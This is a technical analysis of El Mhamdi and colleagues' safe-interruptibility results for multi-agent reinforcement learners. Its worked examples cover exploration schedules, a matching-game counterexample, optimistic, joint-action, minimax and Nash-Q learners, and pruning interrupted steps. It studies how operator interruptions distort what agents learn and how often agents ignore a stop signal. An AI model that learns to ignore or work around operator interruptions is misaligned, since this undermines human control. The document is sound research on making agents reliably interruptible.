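Now εᵐ is cᵐ/√n and (1 − θ)ᵐ is c′ᵐ/√n, so the chance is at least (cc′)ᵐ/(|A| × n), and the sum over all visits is infinite. For m = 1, the formula gives the square root used in the original paper. For the two robots, the chance of a first joint lift becomes 1/(4n). The sum of these chances reaches 1.9 after a thousand visits and 3.6 after a million, and it grows without limit, so the robots are certain to lift together eventually.

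The theorem's claim about ε still holds, because compatibility requires only that some suitable θ exists. With ε = c/n^(1/m), the agents can use a θ that approaches 1 more slowly, such as 1 − θ = c′/(log n)^(1/m), starting from the third visit so that the logarithm is above 1. The chance is then at least (cc′)ᵐ/(|A| × n × log n), and the sum of these bounds over visits also grows without limit, although extremely slowly. The theorem's second choice is correct as printed, because any fixed power of log t grows more slowly than t.

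### The cost in responsiveness

The repair makes the agents slower to obey. With c′ = 1, the repaired schedule gives these response probabilities:

| Number of agents | θ after 100 visits | θ after 10,000 visits | θ after 1,000,000 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.50 |

For ten agents after a million visits to a state, 1,000,000^(1/20) ≈ 2.0, so θ ≈ 1 − 1/2.0 = 0.50, and each agent ignores the button about half the time. If the operator tries to stop all ten at once, the chance that they all respond in the same step is about 0.5¹⁰, or one in a thousand. To reach θ = 0.9, the agents would need 10²⁰ visits to the state, and each additional agent multiplies that number by 100.

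If c is also 1, ε equals 1 − θ, so an agent that isn't responding to the operator acts at random half the time. Even this produces little exploration. With two actions each, ten agents have 1,024 joint actions. The chance of trying one that neither the operator nor the agents favour is 1/(1,024 × n) on the n-th visit, which adds up to only about 1.4% over a million visits. The guarantee holds for unlimited training, and a million visits is far too few to benefit from it.

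A designer could raise θ by choosing a smaller c′. With c′ = 0.1, θ for ten agents is 0.95 after a million visits. But the chance that all ten ignore the operator is proportional to c′ to the tenth power, so such steps become ten billion times rarer than with c′ = 1. The logarithmic schedule has a similar drawback. With c = c′ = 1, it gives a θ of 0.93 after a million steps for any number of agents, compared with 0.50 for ten agents under the repaired schedule. But the chance that ten agents all explore and all ignore the operator in the same step is then below 1 in 10²², while under the repaired schedule it is 1 in a million.

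Orseau and Armstrong left open whether θ could rise faster without losing the convergence guarantees. It can for a single agent if exploration fades more slowly, because only the product of ε and 1 − θ matters. With ε = c/log n and θ = 1 − c′/n, the chance of trying an action is cc′/(|A| × n × log n), whose sum over n is still infinite. Åslund proves a related result for agents whose exploration never fades, for which θ = 1 − c′/n is also enough. With c′ close to 1, an agent using this θ ignores about one call in a million after a million visits, compared with one in a thousand under the square-root schedule.

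The drawback is that the agent keeps making random moves forever. Åslund thinks some lasting randomness is useful, because an attacker who feeds a self-driving car false traffic reports can lead it into an ambush more easily if its route is predictable. But a car should never explore by driving off a cliff, so the thesis adds rules that forbid dangerous actions or make them very unlikely. With ten agents, it is harder to make them obey quickly, even with permanent exploration. The term (1 − θ)ᵐ must still fall no faster than about 1/n, so 1 − θ can fall no faster than about 1/n^(1/10), and θ is only about 0.75 after a million visits.

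### Is the worst case realistic?

El Mhamdi and colleagues concede that their schedules may look very restrictive. They explain that the schedules have to work even if the operator tries to interrupt all the agents at every step. This shouldn't happen in practice, they say, so designers may let ε and θ converge faster.

The arithmetic largely supports the paper. How much interruptions limit exploration depends on how many agents the operator interrupts at the same time in the same state. If the operator only ever interrupts one of the ten, the factor (1 − θ)¹⁰ becomes 1 − θ. That agent can follow the single-agent schedule and reach a θ of 0.999 after a million visits, while ε still depends on the twentieth root of the number of visits. If the operator interrupts no agent on a fixed share of the visits to each state, those visits provide enough exploration, and the agents could obey every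 interruption from the start. The definition also asks for a suitable θ for each given initiation function and interruption policy, so designers may choose θ to fit the operator.

Choosing a θ that rises faster requires knowing how the operator will behave. Anyone who chooses one because they expect few interruptions gives up the claimed resilience to Byzantine operators. The published paper has no experiments showing how much faster θ could rise in practice.

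An operator who rarely interrupts overall may still interrupt every time in particular states. In the paper's example, Adam's initiation function is 1 whenever his car goes fast and Bob's isn't too close, so he calls for an interruption on every visit to those states. He interrupts only one car, which limits the effect on exploration. But if an emergency stop halts all ten robots in a warehouse whenever a person walks onto the floor, every visit to a state with a person on the floor is the worst case. Those are also the states where a response probability of 0.50 would do the most harm.

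Training the shuttle buses in simulation, as El Mhamdi suggested to Brouet, avoids much of this. But if a bus keeps learning on the road with θ at 1, it needs new data from the states in which people stop it, and in those states it can only collect data on what happens when it obeys.

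## A two-action matching game: why independent learners fail

El Mhamdi and colleagues prove (Theorem 3) that independent Q-learners can lack dynamic safe interruptibility even with a neutral learning rule and enough exploration. The proof is a counterexample with two agents, two actions and one state. It covers a single update, but the game is small enough that we can also work out what the agents eventually learn.

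### The game and the proof

At every step, agents a and b each pick 0 or 1. Both earn 1 if they pick the same number and 0 if they don't. Later rewards don't count (γ is 0), so each agent's table has two entries, one for the average reward from picking each number. Neither agent observes the other's pick.

The operator tries to interrupt both agents at every step. The interruption policy makes agent a pick 0 and agent b pick 1. Each agent responds with probability θ, independently of the other.

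Suppose b's table favours 1 and a has just picked 0. The agents match only if b also picks 0. For that, b has to ignore the call, which has probability 1 − θ, then explore, which has probability ε, and then draw 0 from the two numbers. The chance that a earns 1, and that its entry for 0 moves towards 1, is therefore

(ε/2) × (1 − θ)

With ε = 0.1 and both tables, the state and a's own action fixed, a's entry for 0 moves towards 1 with probability 0.05 if θ is 0 and 0.005 if θ is 0.9. The second condition of the definition does not allow this dependence on θ, which proves the theorem.

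Q-learning is still neutral here, as it was for Bob's car. Agents with joint-action tables would not have this problem. The theorem doesn't imply that every team of independent learners fails. For example, if b's picks had no effect on a's reward, interrupting b would not affect what a learned.

### What the agents learn

Now let the agents learn for a long time with θ fixed at 0.9 and ε at 0.1. In 90% of steps, b responds to the operator and picks 1. In the other 10% it follows its base policy, which picks 1 with a probability of at least ε/2 = 0.05 even if b's table favours 0. So b picks 1 in at least

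0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.905

of all steps. The entry of a for 1 settles at 0.905 or higher and its entry for 0 at 0.095 or lower, so a learns to prefer 1. By the same calculation, a picks 0 in at least 90.5% of steps, and b learns to prefer 0.

Each agent comes to prefer the number that the operator forces on the other agent. This preference makes sense while the interruptions last, because whenever agent a is free to choose, picking 1 gives it at least a 90.5% chance of a match.

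When the interruptions stop, a picks 1 with probability 0.95 and b picks 0 with probability 0.95. They match only when exactly one of them picks its less likely number, which happens in 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5% of steps. A pair that had learned to pick the same number would match in 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of steps. Without exploration, these rates would be 0% and 100%.

The agents could correct this by learning further, but it may take them almost as long as the interruptions lasted. Suppose each entry is a plain average of all the rewards the agent has received for that number, and the interruptions lasted N steps. In that time, a picked 1 in about 0.095N steps and 0 in about 0.905N steps, and earned the same total from each, since 0.095 × 0.905 = 0.905 × 0.095. During the next M steps without interruptions, it picks 1 in 0.95M steps and 0 in 0.05M steps, and the totals are again equal. The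 two averages therefore meet when a has picked both numbers equally often:

0.095N + 0.95M = 0.905N + 0.05M, so M = 0.9N

After a million interrupted steps, the agents would keep mismatching for about 900,000 more steps. A constant learning rate would shorten this period because old rewards would count for less.

### When the damage occurs

Agent a is least likely to learn to prefer 1 if b's own table favours 0. In that case b picks 1 with probability θ + (1 − θ) × ε/2, which is above one half if

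θ > (1 − ε)/(2 − ε) = 0.9/1.9 ≈ 0.47

Above this threshold, the agents end up with opposite preferences whatever their initial preferences were, but below it they can coordinate despite the interruptions. At θ = 0.4, for example, if both prefer 0, then b still picks 0 in 0.6 × 0.95 = 57% of steps and a does so in 0.4 + 0.57 = 97%, so neither has a reason to change. Two agents could therefore coordinate well early in training and lose that coordination when the designer raises θ past 0.47. The threshold rises to 0.5 as ε falls to 0, but the definition requires θ to tend to 1, so θ eventually passes the threshold under every permitted schedule.

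The damage also requires an operator who pushes the agents in opposite directions. Suppose the operator interrupts only b. The chance that a's entry for 0 goes up is still (ε/2) × (1 − θ) when b's table favours 1, so the agents still fail the definition. But a learns to prefer 1, b then learns that 1 earns more, and they match in 90.5% of steps after the interruptions stop, so the operator has only decided which number they settle on. A team can therefore fail the definition because of one harmful operator, even if most operators would do no harm.

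### Do interruptions stop agents from reaching an equilibrium?

El Mhamdi and colleagues took the game from *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998), where both agents earn 10 for a match, and made the reward smaller. They say in their introduction that the counterexample is based on the "penalty game" from the same paper, but that game has three actions and a penalty for some mismatches. If the agents pick at random forever, both entries tend to 5 and neither agent has a reason to prefer one number. Claus and Boutilier therefore had the agents favour the number with the higher entry more and more strongly over time. In 100 trials, independent learners coordinated within a few dozen steps, on each number about half the time. Joint-action learners did only slightly better.

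Agents may take longer to settle in other games. In Claus and Boutilier's "climbing game", both agents receive the reward in the cell they jointly choose:

| | Agent 2 picks X | Agent 2 picks Y | Agent 2 picks Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 picks X** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 picks Y** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Agent 1 picks Z** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Both agents began by picking Z, for a reward of 5. Agent 1 then discovered that Y earned 6 against Z, and after it switched, agent 2 discovered that Y earned 7 against Y. They stayed there because neither could gain by changing alone, although they would have earned 11 if both had picked X.

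Claus and Boutilier conclude that the probability of equilibrium play tends to 1 under four conditions. The first two are the usual Q-learning conditions on the learning rate and infinite exploration. The third is that every action always has some chance of being picked, and the fourth is that an agent's chance of picking anything other than its highest-rated action tends to 0. In an argument they describe as somewhat informal, they reason that as exploration fades, enough exploratory moves are less and less likely to come together to move the agents away from an equilibrium. If the agents are not at an equilibrium, one that explores while the others stay put will eventually find a better action.

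Claus and Boutilier write that the Q-values are not guaranteed to converge. El Mhamdi and colleagues cite them as showing that the agents play equilibria with probability 1 in the limit but that the Q-values do not converge. The second claim is too strong, because in Claus and Boutilier's matching game the Q-values for the chosen number tended to 10 and the others to 0.

El Mhamdi and colleagues then say Theorem 3 implies that even this weak form of convergence fails for independent learners that can be interrupted. This doesn't follow, because the theorem's proof shows only that one update depends on θ. An update also depends on θ when the operator interrupts only b, yet those agents settle on an equilibrium.

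But the claim is correct for the operator in the proof. Let θ tend to 1 and ε to 0, slowly enough that both agents keep trying both numbers. With suitable learning rates, a's entry for 1 then tends to 1 and its entry for 0 tends to 0, while b's entries do the reverse. Under the base policies, a ends up picking 1 and b picking 0, and the operator makes a pick 0 and b pick 1. Neither pair is an equilibrium, since either agent would gain by switching.

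This doesn't contradict Claus and Boutilier, because the interrupted agents violate their fourth condition. Agent a rates action 1 higher, but as θ tends to 1, so does the chance that it picks action 0.

### Learners that remember only the best reward

Theorem 3 is about Q-learners, whose entries are averages. *An Algorithm for Distributed Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Lauer and Riedmiller, 2000) proposed independent learners that keep the best result they have seen for each of their own actions. Such an optimistic learner raises an entry when r + γ × max Q(s′, ·) is higher than the current value and otherwise leaves it unchanged. In effect, it assumes that its partners will eventually learn the right actions, so a low reward only means that one of them made a mistake.

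Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, use the climbing game to show why optimistic learning helps. If agent 2 picks at random, agent 1's average rewards are −6.33 for X, −5.67 for Y and 1.67 for Z, so an ordinary independent learner prefers Z. The highest possible rewards for these actions are 11, 7 and 5, so an optimistic learner prefers X. In 500 trials, optimistic learners always reached the best pair of actions, while ordinary Q-learners did so in 16% of trials.

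Lauer and Riedmiller's method was designed to handle exploring partners, but it also handles interrupted ones. In the matching game, if all entries start at 0, both agents' entries for action 0 rise to 1 the first time they both pick it, and stay there. The same happens with action 1. The final values are all 1 for any θ below 1, as long as the agents keep exploring. Interruptions change how often the agents match on each action, but the best reward doesn't depend on how often it occurs.

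Both actions end with the same value, so the agents could still choose different ones. Lauer and Riedmiller prevent this with a second rule: an agent changes its preferred action only when that action no longer has the highest value. After the first match, on 0 for example, both agents see the same reward in the same step and both prefer 0 from then on. A later match on 1 only ties the two values, so neither agent switches. When the interruptions stop, they match in 90.5% of steps, compared with 9.5% for the Q-learners. With θ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the first match takes about 100 steps on average, even if a starts by preferring 0 and b by preferring 1. In that case, the chance of a match per step is 2 × 0.995 × 0.005 ≈ 1%.

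These learners nonetheless fail dynamic safe interruptibility. Before the first match on 0, if a picks 0 while b prefers 1, a's entry jumps to 1 with probability (ε/2) × (1 − θ), as in the proof of Theorem 3. The dependence on θ disappears once the entries reach their final values, but the definition applies to every step. The definition therefore excludes optimistic learners, even though they coordinate well after any interruptions, and includes an agent that explores but never learns.

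In the published version of their paper, El Mhamdi and colleagues write that their results indicate safe interruptibility may not be achievable if agents do not communicate at all. But optimistic learners don't communicate, and interruptions leave their final values unchanged in deterministic games with a shared reward. Fulda and Ventura (2007) note in *Predicting and Preventing Coordination Problems in Cooperative Q-learning Systems* that optimistic learning has the same effect as joint-action learning in deterministic environments, without giving the agents any extra information.

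Optimism depends on the shared reward. It would stop Bob's car from tailgating, because the car's best reward is 1 for keeping back and 0.7 for following closely. But Adam has no reason to drive in a way that maximizes Bob's reward. And if following closely led to a crash one time in a hundred, its entry would still be 0.7, because the entry records only the best reward.

Ignoring bad outcomes can harm agents even when they work as a team. Matignon and colleagues tested two simulated predators that had to catch randomly moving prey together and received a penalty of 50 for colliding or attacking alone. In the last 1,000 trials, optimistic learners caught more prey than ordinary Q-learners but also incurred more penalties (6,109 versus 2,325).

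### Why optimism fails when rewards are random

Matignon and colleagues also tested a version of the climbing game in which both agents picking Y earns 14 or 0 with equal probability. The average is still 7, so X is still the best choice for both. But an optimistic learner keeps 14 as its value for Y and 11 for X, so it prefers Y. The share of trials that ended with the best pair fell from 100% to 7%. In another game, with two to five agents, it fell from 100% to 0% for every team size.

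The final values still don't depend on θ, because a reward of 14 eventually turns up however often the operator interrupts. But they are wrong, because they reflect the luckiest outcome instead of the average one. When an optimistic learner gets 0 for picking Y, it treats this as its partner's mistake, although the partner may have picked Y too.

This limitation was known from the start. In *Karlsruhe Brainstormers*, a description of their simulated robot soccer team, Riedmiller, Merke and colleagues (2001) write that the algorithm covers deterministic environments and that an extension to random ones was under development. For their experiments with cooperating attackers, they used a modified form of single-agent Q-learning. *Logical Team Q-learning* (2020) also reports, in a review of earlier work, that the method does very poorly in random environments.

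Later algorithms are less optimistic. Hysteretic Q-learning, which Matignon and colleagues developed, uses a high learning rate when an entry goes up and a low one when it goes down. In the partly random climbing game, it found the best pair in 82% of trials. But its entries again depend on how often the partner cooperates, and therefore on θ. With learning rates of 0.1 and 0.01, an entry for a number that matches with probability p settles around

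0.1p / (0.1p + 0.01 × (1 − p))

In the matching game with θ = 0.9, this gives agent a entries of 0.99 for 1 (p = 0.905) and 0.51 for 0 (p = 0.095). Agent a still prefers 1, agent b still prefers 0, and they mismatch when the interruptions stop. Changing the two rates doesn't help, because the number that matches more often always gets the higher entry.

Another of their algorithms, recursive FMQ, found the best pair in every trial of the partly random game. It rates an action between its average and its best reward, closer to the best the more often that reward occurs. In the matching game, the average reward and the frequency of the best reward are both p, so the rating is (1 − p) × p + p × 1. The rating is about 0.99 for action 1 and 0.18 for action 0, and the interrupted agents again learn opposite preferences.

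Lauer and Riedmiller proposed a different solution in 2004, described in the survey by Matignon and colleagues. Each agent keeps a list of values for each of its actions, and all the agents independently select the same position in their lists. Each position then stands for one joint action, even though no agent sees what the others do. This method works with random rewards, but the lists grow as fast as a joint-action table. The method also relies on the agents carrying out the actions they select. If the operator overrides agent b, agent a will credit the reward to the wrong joint action unless it knows about the interruption.

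## Joint-action learners: correct values, but not always the right choice

Joint-action learners record each reward under the combination of actions that produced it. Agent a could do this in the matching game if it could see which number b had picked. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove (Theorem 2) that such learners have dynamic safe interruptibility if their learning rule is neutral and ε falls slowly enough that they keep exploring despite the interruptions.

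### The proof of Theorem 2

The requirement on ε takes care of the first condition of the definition, infinite exploration. For the second, fix every agent's table, the state s and the joint action a. Only the reward r and the next state s′ are still open, along with any randomness in the learning rule itself. The probability that the entry for a in s becomes some number q is a sum over every reward and next state that could follow:

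P(new entry = q) = Σ P(rule gives q | tables, s, a, r, s′) × P(r, s′ | s, a)

The first factor doesn't depend on θ because the rule is neutral. The second doesn't either, because in a Markov game the state and joint action determine the probabilities of each reward and next state. The operator can influence which joint action occurs, but we have already fixed that action, and a forced action affects the environment in the same way as a free one. The sum therefore doesn't depend on θ. Since a step changes only one entry, the same is true of the whole table.

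In the matching game, suppose a joint-action learner's entry for "both pick 0" is 0.5 and its learning rate is 0.1. After a step in which both pick 0, the entry becomes 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55, whatever the value of θ.

The agents need to see the actions that all agents carried out, observe the full state and never stop exploring, but they don't need to know whether the operator interrupted anyone. If they see actions or states imperfectly, their updates can again depend on θ.

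Suppose Bob's car keeps separate entries for "Adam's car brakes" and "Adam's car drives on", but its sensors miss one braking in ten. At θ = 0.5, Adam's car braked in 30% of the steps in which Bob's car kept back. Bob's car therefore records 70% + 3% = 73% of these steps as "drives on", but Adam's car actually braked in 3/73 ≈ 4% of those. The "drives on" entry settles at about 1 − 0.8 × 0.04 ≈ 0.97. At θ = 0.9, Adam's car braked in 54% of the steps, so the mislabelled share rises to 5.4/51.4 ≈ 10.5% and the entry settles at about 0.92.

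Learned values can also depend on θ when part of the state is hidden. If Adam calls for braking only on snow, while his car sometimes brakes by itself on any surface, a higher θ means that a larger share of the braking happens on snow. If braking on snow earns a different reward, a car that can't observe the snow will learn a value for braking that depends on θ.

El Mhamdi and colleagues conclude that joint-action learners are not very sensitive to interruptions. This is true of the agents' Q-tables, but the theorem doesn't cover how the agents use those tables to choose actions.

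### A correct table and a worse outcome

A joint-action learner has a value for every joint action but controls only its own part of it, so it needs some assumption about the others. The agents of Claus and Boutilier count how often each of the other agents has picked each action, and treat those shares as probabilities. For two agents, the expected value of a's action x is

EV(x) = Σ (share of b's picks that were y) × Q(x, y)

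where the sum runs over b's possible actions y. This way of predicting comes from game theory, where its name is fictitious play. The counts record what b did, whatever the reason, so a forced move counts as much as a free one.

Consider a game that pays both agents 2 if both pick 0, 1 if both pick 1, and nothing otherwise. Agent b would pick 0, but the operator forces it to pick 1 in 80% of steps. Agent a's table is perfectly correct, with entries of 2, 1, 0 and 0. Its expected values are

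- for picking 0: 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.4
- for picking 1: 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.8

so it picks 1. This is sensible as long as the interruptions continue. But b predicts a in the same way, and once a has picked 1 in more than two thirds of steps, b expects more from 1 as well. It then picks 1 even when it is free to choose.

When the interruptions stop, both agents keep picking 1, even though their tables still show that they would earn 2, twice as much, if both picked 0. Neither gains by switching alone, and each step in which both pick 1 confirms both predictions. In the matching game, the agents eventually corrected their mismatch because either could gain by switching.

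An independent learner would have made the same choice, since its average rewards would be 0.4 for picking 0 and 0.8 for picking 1. Claus and Boutilier observed more generally that joint-action learners compute from predictions roughly the same values that independent learners estimate directly, so the extra information helped them little.

How fast the damage happens depends on how long the agents remember. Suppose both have picked 0 for 1,000 steps before the interruptions begin. After M interrupted steps, a has seen b pick 1 in 0.8M of 1,000 + M steps, and a switches to 1 once this share passes two thirds, when M is 5,000. By then b has seen a pick 0 in all 6,000 steps, so a has to pick 1 for another 12,000 steps before b follows. If the operator stops after 10,000 interrupted steps, b returns to 0 at once and a does so about 1,000 steps later. If the operator stops after more than 17,000,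 both stay with 1.

Shorter memories speed this up. Claus and Boutilier report that predictions based only on recent moves did well in their first experiments, because agents with long records adapt slowly. Tesauro's *Extending Q-Learning to General Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* tests a moving average that gives each new observation a weight of 0.005. If a and b used that average instead of full counts, a would switch after about 360 interrupted steps, and b would follow about 220 steps later.

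### When predictions enter the table

In a game with several states, an agent's predictions about the others can affect the values too. The update uses a value for the next state, and Claus and Boutilier point out that this value may depend on whether the agents coordinate there. El Mhamdi and colleagues set it to the highest entry among all the joint actions. Shoham, Powers and Grenager's *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2003) lists several alternatives, including one that weights the entries by the agent's predictions.

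Whether Bob's car tailgates depends on this difference. Suppose it has a joint-action table and γ = 0.9, and Adam's car brakes in half of the steps in which Bob's car is back. If Bob's car uses the highest entry, being back is worth 10 and being close 9.7, as if Adam never braked, so it keeps its distance. If it uses predictions for each state, being back is worth 6.9 and being close 7, the same as for an independent learner. It then tailgates, even though it observes Adam's car braking every time and records the reward under the right joint action.

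This car example doesn't contradict Theorem 2, which applies only to neutral rules. A rule that uses predictions isn't neutral, because the predictions depend on θ.

Using the highest entry also has a drawback, because it assumes that the other agents will do whatever suits the learning agent best. Shoham and colleagues explain that this is justified when some joint action is best for all the agents, as in a team. But Adam's car has its own rewards. If it learned to slow down on a bad stretch of road, Bob's car would still value that stretch as if Adam's car never slowed down there.

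### Extending the definition

El Mhamdi and colleagues recognize that when a method anticipates other agents, interruptions again affect the choice of actions. They describe how to choose actions as an open question, and propose extending the definition so that the second condition applies to everything the policy depends on, not only the Q-values.

The extension needs more careful wording. For joint-action learners, the second condition holds the joint action fixed. Once we know that b picked 1, a's count of 1s goes up by one, whatever θ is. If we also hold the previous counts fixed, the updated counts pass the test that was supposed to exclude them. A better test would use the long-run value of each quantity. The entries in a's table settle at 2, 1 and 0 for any θ, while b's share of 1s settles at a value that depends on how often b obeys the operator.

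With such a test, the extended definition would exclude both Claus and Boutilier's agents and Tesauro's. But agents could then no longer adapt to how the others have actually been behaving, even when nobody forced that behaviour. One reviewer of the paper by El Mhamdi and colleagues asked for guidance on proving safe interruptibility for algorithms that anticipate other agents, and another asked how learning a model of the interruptions might help. The published paper answers neither question. In the game above, a model that identified b's forced moves would help a great deal, because b's free moves were all 0 at first.

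### Choosing for the worst case

The other response is to choose actions without predicting what other agents will do. In the published version, El Mhamdi and colleagues recommend minimax, because other agents' actions don't affect its choice. A minimax agent picks the policy with the best worst-case result.

In the game that pays 2 or 1, suppose a picks 0 with probability x. It earns 2x on average if b picks 0 and 1 − x if b picks 1. The smaller of these is largest when they are equal, at x = 1/3, so a picks 0 a third of the time and is sure of 2/3 on average whatever b does. This policy depends only on the table, so θ can't affect it once the values are correct. But if both agents use it, they earn

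(1/3)² × 2 + (2/3)² × 1 = 2/3

per step. That is less than the 1 they earned after the interruptions had misled them, and a third of what they could earn. Minimax protects a against a hostile opponent, and b is a partner.

This caution doesn't reduce the reward of Bob's car. In the worst case, the car earns 0.2 in a step by keeping its distance and 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 by following closely, so a minimax car keeps its distance.

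Littman designed the algorithm, introduced in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, for two players with opposite interests. It replaces the max in the Q-learning update with the minimax value of the next state. This generally requires solving a small linear program at every learning step, which Littman considers a problem for long training runs.

Littman tested minimax learning on a simple soccer game on a 4 × 5 grid, training each player for a million steps. Against a hand-built program, the player trained against random moves won 48.1% of games, and the one trained against another minimax learner won 53.7%. In the long run, a minimax player's policy shouldn't depend on its training opponent. Littman's explanation for the difference is that the values hadn't converged yet, and a strong opponent gives a player more practice in the situations that matter. Interruptions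 could have a similar effect, since they also change which situations an agent practises.

The caution helped in the same experiment when Littman trained new opponents specifically to beat each finished player. The two minimax players still won 35.0% and 37.5% of games against them, while players trained with ordinary Q-learning won none.

### Choosing an equilibrium

Nash-Q, the other method that El Mhamdi and colleagues suggest for agents with different interests, treats the Q-values in each state as the payoffs of a small game and uses the value of a Nash equilibrium of that game. Tesauro objects that the values will be wrong if the other agents don't play the equilibrium. But the equilibrium value doesn't depend on how the other agents actually play, which is an advantage for an agent that should learn what they would do without interruptions.

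But an agent needs to know the others' values to find an equilibrium. In Hu's *Learning in Markov Games with Incomplete Information* (1998), each of two agents keeps a second table for the other's values and has to observe the other's rewards to update it. Bob's car would have to observe what Adam's car earned at every step. El Mhamdi and colleagues write that Littman's minimax Q-learning also requires the others' tables, but it keeps only one table, because an opponent with opposite interests earns exactly what the agent loses.

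Nash-Q also has no good way to choose among several equilibria. The game that pays 2 or 1 has three: both agents pick 0, both pick 1, or each independently picks 0 with probability 1/3. Shoham and colleagues argue that the agents would need an oracle to tell them which equilibrium to play, and question why agents with an oracle should learn to coordinate. Convergence proofs for Nash-Q cover only restricted classes of games. Hu and Wellman (2003), in *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, tested it on two grid games that don't meet those restrictions. It always converged in the game with one set of equilibrium values, but sometimes failed to converge in the game with three.

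A team can avoid part of this difficulty when one joint action has the highest value, because each agent can choose its own part of that action. In the game that pays 2 or 1, both agents would pick 0 no matter how often the operator had forced b to pick 1.

Even then, interruptions can make the agents prefer the wrong equilibrium for a while. This is one way to understand the warning of El Mhamdi and colleagues that some entries change more often than others. Suppose all entries start at 0, the learning rate is 0.1, and the operator's interruptions lead the agents to pick 1 together 80 times and 0 together only 5 times. The entry for "both pick 1" is then almost exactly 1, and the entry for "both pick 0" is 2 × (1 − 0.9⁵) ≈ 0.82. Both agents now prefer 1, even though every update was correct. Two more joint picks of 0 would raise the lower entry to 2 × (1 − 0.9⁷) ≈ 1.04, and the agents would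 then prefer 0. As θ rises, though, those two picks may take a long time to occur.

Choosing is harder when several joint actions tie for best. Claus and Boutilier tried a rule in which each agent rates an action by the highest value of any joint action that includes it. Their game pays 10 if both agents pick their first action or both pick their third, −10 if one picks the first and the other the third, and 2 if both pick the second. The agents did badly because the rule gave them no way to coordinate on one of the two best pairs. If each picks the first or third action at random, their average payoff is (10 − 10)/2 = 0. When the rule also used predictions of the other agent's action, they reached one of the best pairs every time, but those predictions make the choice depend on interruptions.

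The designer can instead order the joint actions in advance and have the agents choose the tied one that comes first. This doesn't involve θ, but Wang and Sandholm point out in *Reinforcement Learning to Play an Optimal Nash Equilibrium in Team Markov Games* that it can fail if the agents' rewards contain separate random noise, because the agents may never see an exact tie.

Their own algorithm gives a score of 1 to every joint action whose estimated value is close enough to the best, and 0 to all others. The agents then predict each other's moves from samples of recent ones and choose their own using these scores instead of the values. In the game with rewards of 2 or 1, once the estimates are good enough, only the joint action in which both agents pick 0 scores 1. If agent b is forced to pick 1 in 80% of steps, agent a expects a score of 0.2 from picking 0 and 0 from picking 1, so it picks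 0. Forced moves can still influence which of several equally good joint actions the agents settle on, but this doesn't reduce the team's reward.

Wang and Sandholm prove that their agents reach an optimal equilibrium in any team Markov game. The proof requires the agents to choose their highest-rated action more and more reliably as exploration fades, so it doesn't cover cases where an operator keeps overriding b.

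### The size of the table

All of these methods need a table over joint actions. With ten agents and five actions each, the table has 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 entries per state, while an independent learner needs five. At four bytes per entry, that is about 39 megabytes per state, and every agent keeps its own copy. A Nash-Q agent would need ten such tables.

Filling the table is a bigger obstacle than storing it. The agents have to try every joint action many times in every state. At ten steps per second, trying each one just once in one state would take more than eleven days. A neural network that takes all the agents' actions as input can replace the table, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

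Agents can sometimes reach an equilibrium without joint-action values. *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games* (2026) presents independent learners that do so in both team games and zero-sum games, using only their own rewards. However, an agent can't tell from these rewards whether an operator forced a partner's move.

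## Pruning interrupted steps: the remedy for independent learners

An independent learner could leave interrupted steps out of its estimates if it knew when the operator had overridden another agent. The remedy from El Mhamdi and colleagues provides this information. At the end of each step, before updating its Q-values, every agent receives a signal that is 1 if at least one agent followed its interruption policy in that step, and 0 otherwise. If the signal is 1, all the agents discard the step. They still carry out the forced actions and move to the next state, but their Q-values don't change.

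The signal indicates whether agents responded to the operator's call for an interruption. If every agent ignores the call, the signal is 0 and the agents keep the step. When the operator calls for an interruption at every step, the agents get data only from the calls they ignore.

### The matching game with pruning

The operator in the matching game is of this kind, always trying to make agent a pick 0 and agent b pick 1. If θ is 0.9, ε is 0.1, and b's table favours 0, a's entry for 0 settles at 0.095 without pruning.

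With pruning, agent a learns only from steps in which neither agent responds to the operator, which make up 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of all steps. In those steps, agent b follows its base policy and picks action 0 with probability 0.95. Agent a's entry for action 0 therefore settles at 0.95 and its entry for action 1 at 0.05, as they would without an operator.

Because this game has only one state, nothing changes during a discarded step. If ε and the learning rate are constant, the kept steps look exactly like the experience of two uninterrupted agents, so the pair learns what those agents would learn, but about 100 times more slowly. An operator who interrupts only b also can no longer decide which number the agents settle on. In games with several states, the operator keeps some influence because the discarded steps still move the agents and so affect which states they practise in.

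### Why the kept steps do not depend on θ

The proof uses two lemmas. Write Θ for the interruption signal, s for the state, a for the joint action, r for the reward and s′ for the next state. Lemma 2 states that

P(Θ | s, a, r, s′) = P(Θ | s, a)

In other words, once we know the state and the joint action, the reward and next state tell us nothing more about whether there was an interruption. To prove this, El Mhamdi and colleagues write the probability of r, s′ and Θ together in two ways:

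P(r, s′ | s, a, Θ) × P(Θ | s, a) = P(Θ | s, a, r, s′) × P(r, s′ | s, a)

The environment produces r and s′ from s and a alone, so the first factor on the left equals the last factor on the right. That factor is nonzero because the step happened, so it cancels.

Lemma 2 isn't enough for independent learners, which don't see the joint action. In the matching game, agent a's reward can reveal whether the operator interrupted b. If a picks 0 and earns 1, the operator can't have interrupted b, because b's interruption policy always picks 1.

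Lemma 1 covers what such an agent does see. It states that in the kept steps, the probabilities of the reward and next state don't depend on θ, given the state, the agent's own action aᵢ and the tables Q. For a kept step, these probabilities are

P(r, s′ | s, aᵢ, Q, Θ = 0) = Σ P(r, s′ | s, a) × P(a | s, aᵢ, Q, Θ = 0)

where the sum runs over all joint actions that include aᵢ. The first factor comes from the environment. The second is the probability of the other agents' actions, given that nobody was interrupted, and the proof depends on this factor being the same as if θ were 0. El Mhamdi and colleagues use this equality in the last line of their proof without explaining it.

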